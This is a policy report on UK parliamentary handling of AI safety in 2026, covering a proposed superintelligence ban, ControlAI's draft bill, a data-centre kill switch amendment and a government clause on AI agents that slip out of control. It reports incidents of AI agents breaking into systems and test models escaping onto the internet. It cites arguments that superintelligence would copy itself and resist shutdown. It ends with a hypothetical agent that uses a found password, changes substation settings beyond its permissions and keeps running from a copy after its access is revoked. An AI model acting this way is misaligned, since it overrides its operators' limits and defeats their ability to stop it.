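Four more MPs intervened briefly in December, so the Commons had clearly the largest turnout, but its members were much less likely to talk about superintelligence. Mohamed defined it as AI that "significantly exceeds the upper limit of human intellectual ability across all domains", and warned that it could end the human species. Most later speakers used their three minutes for other subjects, including scams, chatbots that give children dangerous advice, and authors' rights. Mark Sewards of Labour described the AI version of himself that he had offered to constituents and had just shut down.

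Only Ben Lake, of Plaid Cymru, asked for a prohibition. He said it must be global, include the US and China, and last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe. Mohamed, Anneliese Dodds, the independent Shockat Adam and the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins called for the AI bill, and Dodds wanted it to require tests of frontier models before release. Martin Wrigley, also a Liberal Democrat, was doubtful and compared regulating AI to regulating the wheel rather than the car.

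The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, criticised Labour's inconsistency over the bill but called the idea that hostile states would obey international rules "naive at best and dangerous at worst". In reply, Narayan would not predict future legislation but said he would keep Parliament updated on the timing of any consultation.

MPs returned to Westminster Hall on 8 July 2026 to discuss AI's effect on society. Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI* (2026) shows the Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan opening the debate by calling for radical changes to tax, welfare and industrial policy. He had raised superintelligence and the need for global agreement in December.

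Narayan, the minister, responded to the summer's break-ins by AI agents with a written statement on 7 September, which he also issued in the Lords. MPs could not question him on it as they could have after an oral statement. AISI had suffered one of these incidents during its own testing, and had stopped the work while it investigated. Its tests had also found that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every five months. The government had committed £115 million to programmes on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

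Three days earlier Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had written to ask Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The statement didn't mention those commitments, which she could have asked about again in the chamber.

Lake eventually secured time for a debate in the main Commons chamber. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced one for the evening of 26 October, but *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) previewed another for 19 November and called it the chamber's first on the subject. The October debate may have been postponed, or Lake may not have counted it as the first. The *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026) shows other business until 7pm, which would have left him only the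 short debate that closes the day.

Lake planned to ask in November for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, limits on "runaway machine intelligence", and British leadership on an international agreement during the G20 presidency. His aims had changed little since the previous December, but by November he could cite AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the US.

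### Why the Lords went further

The Lords led on superintelligence, but MPs had debated AI safety in general first and in larger numbers. This is partly because of how members framed the debates. Mohamed's subject was "AI safety", which is very broad, whereas Hunt asked specifically about a moratorium on superintelligence, so speakers responding to him said more about moratoriums.

Peers also have no constituents, so they can more easily give their time to a danger that may be years away. In December the Democratic Unionist MP Jim Shannon said that people came to his office every day worried about scam messages, and an MP with three minutes to speak has good reason to spend them on that. Some peers have relevant experience. Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years, and Neville-Jones is a former security minister.

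ControlAI's May list had 44 members from each House, so greater support for the campaign does not explain the difference between the Houses. ControlAI's practical help may have mattered more, as both peers who opened the January debates thanked it. The debates also depended on members' own interest, and Fairfax said he had first spoken about AI in the Lords in his twenties.

The Lords has no regular slot for AI. In October 2026 Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the House might pilot one because the technology was moving fast. The reply, published by UK Parliament, was that existing procedures were flexible enough and that the relevant committee had no plans for a trial. The House will probably keep relying on individual members to raise the subject.

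### What a debate without a vote can do

MPs ended the December debate by agreeing, without a vote, "That this House has considered AI safety", and decided nothing else. A Question for Short Debate ends without any resolution.

Members can quote ministers' earlier statements when questioning the government. According to Westminster Brief (2026), when Clement-Jones pressed Leong on 3 February about ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI, he quoted Lloyd's praise of it from five days earlier and remarked, "Fine words, my Lords." His remark highlighted that the government was praising a treaty it had not ratified.

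Debates also let ideas gain support. Harding first proposed a Warnock-style inquiry in a committee room on 8 January, and Hunt and Tarassenko had backed it within four weeks. An MP or peer who wanted to put it into an amendment would now know which peers to approach. The debates also showed how divided peers were about a moratorium, which a list of signatures could not have shown.

A debate may influence ministers long afterwards, although this is difficult to prove. Hunt had asked for an international agreement to keep superintelligence controllable. Ten months later, Burnham said that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and called for an international agreement on human control, as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). The summer's incidents and AISI's warning to the Prime Minister are much more likely reasons for Burnham's call, which did not propose a moratorium.

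## The Artificial Superintelligence Bill and other backbench bills

The peers who asked for a moratorium in January did not offer a legal text. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, asked the Commons for leave to introduce a bill that would ban superintelligence in the UK. The House agreed, but the government had already said it would not support the bill, and MPs have almost certainly not debated it since. The draft that ControlAI wrote for the bill describes a British ban in far more detail than anyone did in the debates.

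### How Sobel came to want a ban

Sobel began with a more modest request in his December 2025 LabourList article, where he proposed AISI as the regulator under a narrow law and asked for rules that would steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence. He attributed the government's delay to "competing priorities". The King's Speech five months later did not mention AI.

By the time Burnham had formed his government, Sobel wanted a ban on superintelligent AI. He announced the bill in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that AI systems being tested had reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Sobel had already proposed the kill switch amendment, and he still thought ministers needed that power. But he argued that nobody could control a superintelligent system once it existed, because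 it would copy itself and resist shutdown.

He admitted that his bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement", but he thought it would force the government to confront the threat.

### The speech and the government's reply

UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026), the official calendar, lists Sobel's motion after Treasury questions, an urgent question on the Falkland Islands and two ministerial statements. The government had already taken the view that a ban was not the "right approach", according to an article by Figueiredo that described the bill as still to be presented.

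Sobel told MPs that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He praised what AI could do for science and medicine, but said superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool. If a company built it in Britain, he said, it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize control of critical infrastructure and run influence operations. "We need to take back control," he said, using the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union.

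In the passages that Pinsent Masons quotes, Sobel talks about security and sovereignty and does not mention extinction, which is ControlAI's main reason for wanting a ban. This was probably sensible, because an MP who doubts that AI could kill everyone may still worry about an attack on the electricity grid.

Pinsent Masons mentions no opposing speech and no vote. Even if nobody opposed the motion, leave to introduce a bill is weak evidence of MPs' views.

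### What text is before the House

According to Stan, Sobel's bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI published its draft the day before his speech. The draft's long title, which states the bill's purpose, contains the same phrase and adds "to establish monitoring and control powers".

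Pinsent Masons treats ControlAI's draft and the Commons bill as one bill, and in substance they probably are. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the group wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, for sympathetic lawmakers to introduce. On another page, ControlAI says it has briefed the Prime Minister's office and invites any parliamentarian to "table our bill". But ControlAI's text is called the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, while the Commons calendar lists the Artificial Superintelligence Bill.

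The difference matters because the Commons may never have printed more than a title and a single sentence for Sobel's bill. If it has not, MPs formally have only the long title before them. Sobel could change ControlAI's text before having it printed, so the draft is a guide to his bill but may not match it in every detail.

### What ControlAI's draft would prohibit

Section 3 of ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to intelligence, so a system that outperformed every scientist at physics but could not get round the authorities would be legal, at least under this section.

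It would be a crime to intentionally develop such a system, to recklessly risk developing one, or to deploy or operate one. A company could not defend itself by showing that it meant well or had followed a voluntary safety code. The ban would bind the Crown, so the government could not build a superintelligent system either.

Waiting until a superintelligent system exists would defeat the purpose, so most of the draft concerns what it calls precursors:

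- Precursor resources are the inputs that a developer needs, above all computing power. Ministers could require large suppliers to keep a register of their customers and what each one uses the computing power for.
- Precursor skills are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, where an AI system can do these things without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to set precautions that developers must take against improving them, such as filtering training data.
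- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would bring superintelligence much closer. The draft names one, automated AI research, and makes it a crime to pursue it.

The ban on automated research would affect work that companies already do. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs on 30 November, and that Byrne published with the transcript, AISI said that companies were using AI to build their next models. However, the draft bans this research only where the AI system sets or materially influences the goals or methods and no human has approved them before each main stage. A company could keep much of its automation by having someone sign off each stage, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether that person had reviewed the plans carefully or simply approved them.

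The draft also gives ministers powers to act before anyone has committed an offence. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its systems without letting the company see the results. Ministers could order a developer to stop work for up to six months if one of its models was approaching a dangerous level of a precursor skill, even if the developer had broken no rule. They could renew the order as often as they liked, provided they reviewed it and gave Parliament their reasons each time.

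An individual who built, deployed or operated superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, the same ceiling as in the Online Safety Act 2023. A court would also have to order the model destroyed, unless it was needed as evidence. These penalties would also apply to automated AI research, so a laboratory director could in theory get a life sentence for a project that never came close to superintelligence.

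Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that his bill "gives legs" to the plan of Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientific officer, who thinks the world should not build superintelligent AI yet. The draft goes further than Irving's "yet" implies, because it has no end date and no procedure for lifting the ban if researchers find a way to control superintelligence. Parliament would have to pass another Act to end the ban. The 2025 text that Lord Browne signed set out conditions for ending the prohibition.

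The draft also contains errors. For example, section 20 sets the fine for developers who ignore the required precautions, but it refers to the wrong subsection, one that requires ministers to review their own assessment. Lawyers could fix such errors quickly if the bill reached committee.

### What happened on 13 November

The Commons set the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November. In late October, UK Parliament listed it 12th of the 28 private members' bills for that day, one place ahead of Dame Chi Onwurah's bill on personal data.

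MPs almost certainly did not get to debate Sobel's bill. Five of the 11 bills ahead of it, all from the Conservative MP for Christchurch, were again awaiting second reading on UK Parliament's list for 4 December. The House takes the bills in order, so it would normally have dealt with those five before reaching his. If the clerk read out the title of Sobel's bill at 2.30pm, a government whip would have been expected to object. Sobel may also have postponed the second reading himself beforehand.

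His bill was not on the 4 December list, most likely because he has chosen a later Friday. A bill also leaves the list if it passes second reading without objection, but the government is very unlikely to have let a ban it had publicly rejected pass that way. The bill was therefore very probably still awaiting its second reading in early December.

### Whether the law can define superintelligence

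Ministers told peers in January that people still disagreed about what superintelligence means, and legislators have since proposed differing definitions. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the kill switch amendment's own definition, which adds a threat to international stability. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 23 September to ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

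ControlAI's definition is better than the first half of the American one because it does not depend on which human abilities count or how to measure them all. It also excludes specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which cannot circumvent the police. But nobody can safely test whether a system could neutralise the army, so prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that it could, using expert opinion about a hypothetical event.

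Parliament has dealt with a similar difficulty before. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 prohibits developing any biological agent of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, without listing the banned agents. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. So Parliament can define a serious criminal offence with a general description and leave the courts to apply it. The comparison is limited, though, because experts can examine a stockpile of anthrax and agree on what it is, and they may not be able to do the same with an AI system.

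The draft responds by relying on the precursor skills, which are easier to measure. AISI already tests how well models can hack, and ministers could set thresholds based on tests like these. But this opens ControlAI's draft to much the same criticism that Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes of the American bill, which is that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Under section 7 of ControlAI's draft, anyone who deliberately makes a material improvement in a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and could go to prison for life.

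Some of the skills cover fairly ordinary products. An AI agent that ran an online shop and paid for its own web hosting would have some ability to acquire financial resources. An agent that could design a delivery drone by itself might count as developing dangerous technology. A British security firm that trained an agent to break into clients' networks with their permission would be improving a skill that the draft treats as a step towards superintelligence. ControlAI surely does not want to imprison the people who make these products, and prosecutors would probably leave them alone, but a criminal law should not depend on prosecutors' discretion.

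Parliament could keep the basic idea but limit the precursor offences to the largest models, or to performance above a threshold that AISI had tested and ministers had published. The draft already takes some account of the problem by requiring ministers to keep the cost of the precautions proportionate to the risk. The difficulty of defining superintelligence is a good reason to rewrite the precursor sections, but a weaker reason to reject a ban altogether.

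### Whether a British ban matters if developers are abroad

A ban in one country cannot stop a company from building superintelligence in another. A peer made this point to ministers in January, saying that people could do AI research "in effect, anywhere" (Westminster Brief). The draft has this limit too, since under section 38 nobody commits an offence through activities that take place wholly outside the UK.

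The ban would still reach some foreign companies. It would apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the UK, and a parent company that directed the work from abroad could face prosecution along with its British staff. This matters because one leading developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London. The ban would also prevent foreign companies from deploying a superintelligent system in the UK, though the draft does not make clear what would happen if British customers used one that ran in an overseas data centre.

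Google could respond by moving research to California. Britain would then lose the jobs, and nobody would be safer unless other countries adopted a ban too. Sobel and Lord Browne accept that the problem needs an international solution and see the British ban as a first step towards it.

Browne makes this case most fully in his RUSI article. He argues that a superintelligent system would be a threat in itself, unlike a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument under someone's command. He says no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments could in principle agree to prohibit it. He wants the UK to start because it hosted the first AI safety summit and set up the first government institute to test advanced AI.

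The argument works if governments believe that nobody could control superintelligence. A government that trusts its own companies to control it has a strong reason to build it first. Browne also points out that AISI could not defend the country if someone built a superintelligent system abroad. A ban on British soil has the same limit, so his case depends on the coalition of states that he wants to form after it.

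He also recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. He says AI scientists can offer no comparable reassurance. This is a good argument for caution, though without a reliable calculation, nobody can say how large the danger is. The argument justifies asking for much better evidence before anyone builds superintelligence, whether or not Britain acts first.

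The draft would legally require ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition, hold or co-host an international meeting of ministers at least every six months, and report to Parliament each year. A reluctant government could comply by holding meetings that achieved nothing. But it would have to publish its negotiating objectives, which would give members more to question than ministers have given them so far.

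A British ban might make British diplomats more credible, because they would be asking other countries to accept a rule Britain had already adopted. It could also annoy the US government, whose co-operation matters most. Cappelletti reports that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI and that the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Support for that bill from people inside AI companies is more encouraging for Sobel. A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, said that a ban on developing superintelligence "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future".

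On balance, a national ban would do little to reduce the danger directly. Its value depends on whether it would help bring about an international agreement, and there is little evidence either way. Parliament passed the Biological Weapons Act to implement a treaty Britain had already signed, so the Act is not a precedent for passing a national ban before a treaty exists.

### What a ban would cost

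Private members' bills do not come with the official cost estimate that usually accompanies government bills, so any assessment of the Artificial Superintelligence Bill has to start from its text.

Britain would lose very little at present by banning only superintelligence, since by Narayan's own account the country is in no position to build it. The ban would rule out building superintelligence in Britain later, but that would be a real loss only if someone learned to control it.

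Most of the burden would come from the precursor rules. AISI's measurements show hacking ability growing so fast that almost every new general-purpose model would be a material improvement in at least one precursor skill. Under section 8, a court would then presume that the developer had run a substantial risk of creating superintelligence. The developer could respond that it had taken the required precautions and given the risk proper thought. Even so, many companies would probably not let staff in London work on their best models, because a mistake could lead to prosecution.

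The draft would also hamper defence, because the same skills that help an attacker break into a computer system help a defender find the weakness first, as officials did in the government's own pilots. It would make it harder for British companies to build a model for this work. Officials could still buy a foreign one, but the country would depend more on American suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with Sobel's appeal to sovereignty. Browne replies that real sovereignty means humans staying in control of AI. That argument is fair for superintelligence but much weaker for a security tool that finds bugs.

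Ministers also fear losing access to foreign models if Britain legislates. This worry applies less to ControlAI's draft than to compulsory testing, because under the draft a foreign company could keep selling existing kinds of models in Britain without asking for approval. Foreign companies, particularly those with British laboratories, might still see the law as hostile.

Supporters can reply that these drawbacks are small compared with even a modest chance of losing control of a superintelligent system, which is true if the ban would lower that chance. A version with tighter precursor rules would keep most of the diplomatic value with far fewer drawbacks. The government has kept to narrower measures, such as the AI agent clause it proposed in October, which leaves companies free to try to build superintelligence.

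### Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, began trying to legislate on AI well before Sobel, and for a quite different purpose. He introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023, when his own party was in government. At second reading the following March, he told peers that it was "time to legislate and to lead" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024).

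The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* has nine clauses and does not ban any kind of AI. Ministers would have had to create an AI Authority to check whether existing regulators were dealing with AI properly and to find gaps between them. Businesses that developed or used AI would have had to appoint a responsible officer. Developers would have had to keep records of the data they trained their models on, and customers would have seen labels on AI products. The bill also provided for sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision.

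Holmes left most of the detail to regulations, so it is hard to say how strict the system would have been. But its scope was broad, and even a high-street estate agent with a chatbot would have needed a responsible officer, as would the chatbot's developer. Ministers' objection to an all-encompassing AI bill applies much better to Holmes's bill than to Labour's own promise.

The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but the general election ended the session before MPs could debate it. Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025. That version never got beyond first reading, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), and lapsed when the session ended in 2026. On 4 June 2026, with no bill before the House, he had eight minutes to speak on a Question for Short Debate that asked ministers for their view of the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Parallel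 Parliament (2026)).

| | Sobel's bill | ControlAI's draft | Holmes's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Superintelligence | Superintelligence and its precursors | AI in general |
| Would prohibit | Developing, deploying or operating it | The same, plus automated AI research | Nothing outright |
| Would require | Unclear without a full text | Precautions by developers, registers of computing customers, and efforts to agree a treaty | A new AI Authority, responsible officers, data records and labels |
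| Maximum penalty | Unclear without a full text | Life imprisonment, or a fine of £18 million or 10% of turnover if greater | Left to regulations |
| Furthest stage | Introduced in the Commons, with a date for second reading | No formal stage of its own | Passed by the Lords in 2024 |

Holmes got further than Sobel mainly because he is a peer. The Lords has no equivalent of the 2.30pm objection and rarely refuses a private member's bill a second reading, so a patient sponsor can often get one through that House.

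ControlAI's signatories had asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and neither Holmes nor Sobel proposed quite that. Holmes would have regulated far more than those systems, and the long title of Sobel's bill concerns a kind of system that does not exist yet. The precautions in ControlAI's draft come closest, since they would place enforceable duties on companies that are training models now. A backbencher could propose those precautions without the draft's ban and limit them to the largest developers. Labour MPs would find that version easier to support, because their party promised something very similar in 2024.

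## Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

A proposal attached to a government bill avoids the Friday queue that held up Sobel's ban. In 2026 the obvious choice was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not about AI when ministers introduced it. MPs and peers tried to add a power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency, and the government later added its own clause on AI agents that escape control. MPs never voted on the shutdown power. The Lords agreed to the government's clause in October, but the bill had very probably not become law by early December.

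### What the bill covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates the NIS Regulations of 2018, which the UK inherited from the European Union. A minister told peers at second reading that the regulations apply to essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). An electricity company, for example, must take proportionate steps to protect the computer systems it depends on and report serious incidents.

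The bill extends these rules to large data centres and to managed service providers, which run IT systems for other organisations. It also lets regulators designate critical suppliers, companies whose failure could disrupt an essential service. A company can fall within the rules even if it is established abroad, provided it offers relevant services in the UK, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Most regulated organisations would have to give a first warning of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Twelve regulators enforce the regime, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers data centres.

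Ministers would gain two powers that matter for AI. Clause 29 would let them make further regulations on the security of essential systems. Part 4 would let them give orders, called directions, to a regulated organisation when a threat to its systems puts national security at risk.

The government kept the bill's scope narrow. When MPs proposed adding food and retail, Narayan replied that the regime was for services whose disruption could threaten life and that had few alternatives. Dame Chi Onwurah pointed out that the bill would therefore have done nothing about the recent attacks on Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover, the second of which cost an estimated £1.6 billion or more. Narayan also described the bill as "intentionally technology and incident-agnostic" (Hansard (2026)). AI was relevant to the bill only as software that an essential service might use, or as a tool for attacking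 one.

The dates up to early September come from UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

| Date | Stage or event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Ministers introduce the bill in the Commons |
| 6 January 2026 | Commons second reading |
| February 2026 | Commons committee stage |
| 14 May 2026 | Ministers reintroduce the bill in the new session |
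| 16 June 2026 | Commons report stage, with debate on the kill switch amendment, and third reading |
| 14 July 2026 | Lords second reading |
| From 1 September 2026 | Lords committee stage |
| 19 October 2026 | The government tables the AI agent clause |
| 26 October 2026 | Lords report stage, where peers agree to the clause |
| 2 November 2026 | Lords third reading |

PauseAI UK and other organisations sent written evidence to the Commons committee in February. Sobel later made the first AI proposal to attract much support.

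### The kill switch amendment

On 2 June Sobel told MPs that Britain could not "pull the plug" if AI launched a dangerous cyber attack or took over the country's data centres (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). He had worked with ControlAI on new clause 12, which would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one.

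The amendment provided that regulations "may" confer that power, so ministers would have had to write the regulations before the power existed, and could have decided not to. Its firmest requirements were that ministers publish guidance for public authorities and report every six months on what might cause an AI emergency.

If ministers had made the regulations, they could have ordered a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe that three things were true:

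- Something had compromised one or more of the computer systems that the bill protects.
- An AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused the compromise or contributed to it.
- The compromise was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

The second condition covered a criminal using AI as well as a system acting by itself. But Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* limited the condition to AI available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to the operators of essential services. A model that a company was still training would usually be available to neither. The power might therefore not have applied in the case that worries ControlAI most, a superintelligent system that escapes from a laboratory before its release.

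Operators of data centres used for training would still have needed shutdown equipment, a secure line to the minister and regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have had to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent it happening again before they could restart.

These preparations were probably the most useful part of the proposal. Ministers can already make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Sobel cited as a precedent. But a legal power to order a shutdown is much less useful if data centre staff cannot confirm that the order is genuine, or cannot turn off one AI system without also taking a hospital's records offline.

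The drafting had weaknesses that a committee could have fixed. Sobel told MPs that any operator who received a shutdown order could go straight to the High Court. But his text gave operators that right only when ministers used enforcement powers over a suspected offence, for example by closing the premises. An operator who obeyed the order had no express route to compensation.

### Whether the amendment defined superintelligence

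The amendment ends with a list of subjects for the six-monthly reports. The list includes AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, and adds that such systems include those "described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI, which quotes the description of these capabilities, overstates what the text does when it says that the amendment "defines superintelligence" and could have been the first definition in law if it had passed.

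This describes a group of systems that includes superintelligence, but leaves open whether every system in the group is superintelligent. The description would also have had very little legal effect. Ministers could have ordered a shutdown without deciding whether a system was superintelligent, and building a superintelligent system would not have been an offence. The definition in ControlAI's later draft bill has far more legal effect, because that bill's ban depends on it.

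Still, the reporting duty would have required ministers to tell Parliament twice a year how close such systems were. Ministers would have struggled to keep repeating a stock sentence about debate and uncertainty.

### The debate on 16 June

Eleven MPs had added their names to Sobel's by early June: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. One of the Conservatives was Sir Desmond Swayne, the winner of the May ballot.

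Sobel argued that the cost would be small, because only a handful of data centres would need new equipment and some already had it. He compared this with the cost of cyber attacks, such as the one in 2024 on Synnovis, which provides tests for the NHS. That attack disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. The comparison is not very helpful, because that was an ordinary ransomware attack by criminals, and a minister with a kill switch would have had no AI system to turn off.

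Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, made a better argument, based on experience with social media. The government had announced a ban on social media for under-16s that week, and she said the difficulty of introducing it showed what happens when Parliament waits more than a decade to regulate a technology. She wanted ministers to have control of AI before they needed it. Luke Myer, another Labour MP, also supported last-resort powers over data centres. A cyber attack in 2020 had taken down his local council's online services, at a cost of more than £10 million.

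Narayan replied that the bill already gave ministers what they needed. Under Part 4, he said, a direction could "require an entity to cease using and isolate an AI model". His answer was reasonable on the legal power, since ministers would be able to direct large data centres, but it did not address the equipment, secure lines and drills. Sobel asked for a meeting, and Hansard records no immediate answer.

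He had already said he would not push the amendment to a vote. Forcing one would have made Labour colleagues vote against him, and he would almost certainly have lost. MPs voted down three other amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The closest vote was 246 to 162. The bill then passed third reading without a vote.

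MPs also left Amendment 6, another AI proposal, undecided. If a reported cyber incident materially involved machine learning, the national team that receives such reports would have had to send the technical details to AISI within 72 hours (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). The amendment would have cost almost nothing, placed no new burden on companies, and given AISI evidence from real incidents to compare with its own tests.

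### The peers' version

The summer's break-ins by AI agents came between the Commons debate and the Lords committee stage, giving peers a stronger case than Sobel had in June. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had pressed ministers about an AI bill in January, proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

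Peers held the bill's committee stage in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber and does not vote. An amendment can pass there only if nobody objects, so the minister's opposition is enough to stop it. Members normally use the stage to get a reply from the minister, then decide whether to bring the proposal back at report stage, when the House can vote. By report stage, the government had tabled its own clause on AI agents.

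Kelly reports the criticism that a kill switch is only a partial answer, because British firms rely heavily on foreign technology. A minister in London can order a data centre in Slough to shut down, but not one in Virginia. If a dangerous agent were running on servers abroad, a British minister could only tell UK organisations to disconnect from it. The US government has more control. In June it used export controls to stop people outside the country from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Ward told MPs.

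Sobel later argued for a ban on the grounds that a superintelligent system would copy itself and resist shutdown. If so, shutting down a few British buildings would probably come too late to stop it. A kill switch makes most sense for AI that is dangerous but much less capable, such as an agent stuck in a damaging loop or a criminal's hacking tool running on rented servers.

Peers also proposed other changes to the rules on data centres, which the bill covers only above a certain size, measured by the electrical load of their computers. Baroness Kidron wanted Ofcom to be able to include a smaller data centre if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)). That would help address risks from AI, because a small data centre can run an agent that does a great deal of damage elsewhere.

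### The AI agent clause

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering changes to the bill. A week later Baroness Lloyd of Effra tabled the AI agent clause for the government. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers wanted to find out how AI security incidents happen to prevent them from recurring. The clause lets ministers make regulations for this purpose and works in five steps.

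Ministers could use the power only if a computer system has been compromised and the compromise may be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The word "may" matters because, after a break-in, nobody knows at first whether a hacker, a software fault or an agent that ignored its instructions caused it, and investigators often have to examine the agent to find out. If ministers had to prove the cause first, they could seldom use the power. The drawback is that almost any unexplained failure in a system that uses an agent might qualify.

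Oversight and control are also different. A company loses control when it cannot stop an agent or change what it is doing. It could lose oversight by failing to keep proper logs, even if the agent was behaving well. If a criminal directed an agent to attack a hospital and the agent followed instructions, the criminal would have both oversight and control, so the attack would fall outside the trigger. The hospital would report it as an ordinary cyber incident.

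The clause leaves its definitions to regulations, and its reach will depend largely on those definitions. A narrow definition of an AI agent might cover only systems that can plan and carry out long tasks without approval. A broad one could include a customer service chatbot that can issue refunds. Defining the term in regulations makes sense because the technology changes every few months and ministers can amend regulations much faster than Parliament can amend an Act. But as a result, peers agreed to the clause without knowing exactly which systems it would cover.

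Regulations could allow officials to inspect companies and test their systems. Smith adds that ministers could require developers to test their own models. These powers are the most important part of the clause because AISI tests models only with the companies' agreement. British law could for the first time force an AI developer to submit a model for security testing, but only after something had gone wrong.

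**Penalties.** A company that refused to co-operate could face a penalty. Without one, the inspection power would be little better than the present voluntary arrangement. In the bill as introduced, the most serious breaches of the ordinary security duties carry a fine of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a large AI company, that would be the turnover figure.

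**Approval.** Both Houses must approve the regulations before they take effect. Ministers have also promised to consult industry first.

The clause and Sobel's amendment deal with different parts of the same problem, as the table shows.

| | Kill switch amendment | AI agent clause |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To stop an emergency | To find out what caused an incident and prevent another |
| Role of AI | AI caused the compromise or contributed to it | Loss of oversight or control of an AI agent may have caused it |
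| How serious it must be | Catastrophic risk | No catastrophe needed |
| Covers criminals who use AI as intended | Yes | Apparently not |
| What ministers could do | Order a shutdown | Have companies inspected and AI systems tested |
| Needs regulations first | Yes | Yes |
| Result | The Commons debated it without a vote | The Lords agreed to it on 26 October |

The government's version is less dramatic, but ministers would probably use it more often. By October there had been several incidents well short of a catastrophe, and nobody in government had a legal right to examine the agents involved.

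### An energy company loses control of an agent

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs and reroute power around faults. An American company developed the underlying model, which runs in a large data centre in England. A British IT firm set up and manages the agent. One night the agent plans a change it lacks permission to make. It finds an engineer's password in an old file, logs in and alters the settings at several substations. When staff cancel its access, it carries on from a copy it has started on another server.

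The energy company would have the clearest duties. It should already have taken sensible precautions, such as limiting what the agent could reach and not leaving passwords in old files. Once it knew about the incident, it would have 24 hours to warn its regulator and the national cyber security authorities, and 72 hours to send a fuller report.

The position of the others depends on their role:

| Organisation | Duties once the bill is in force | Whether the AI agent clause could reach it |
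|---|---|---|
| Energy company | Protect its systems and report the incident | Yes |
| British IT firm | Much the same, if it counts as a managed service provider | Probably |
| Data centre | Protect the site and report incidents that affect it | Possibly, if officials need access to the server |
| American developer | None, unless a regulator designates it as a critical supplier | It depends on the regulations |

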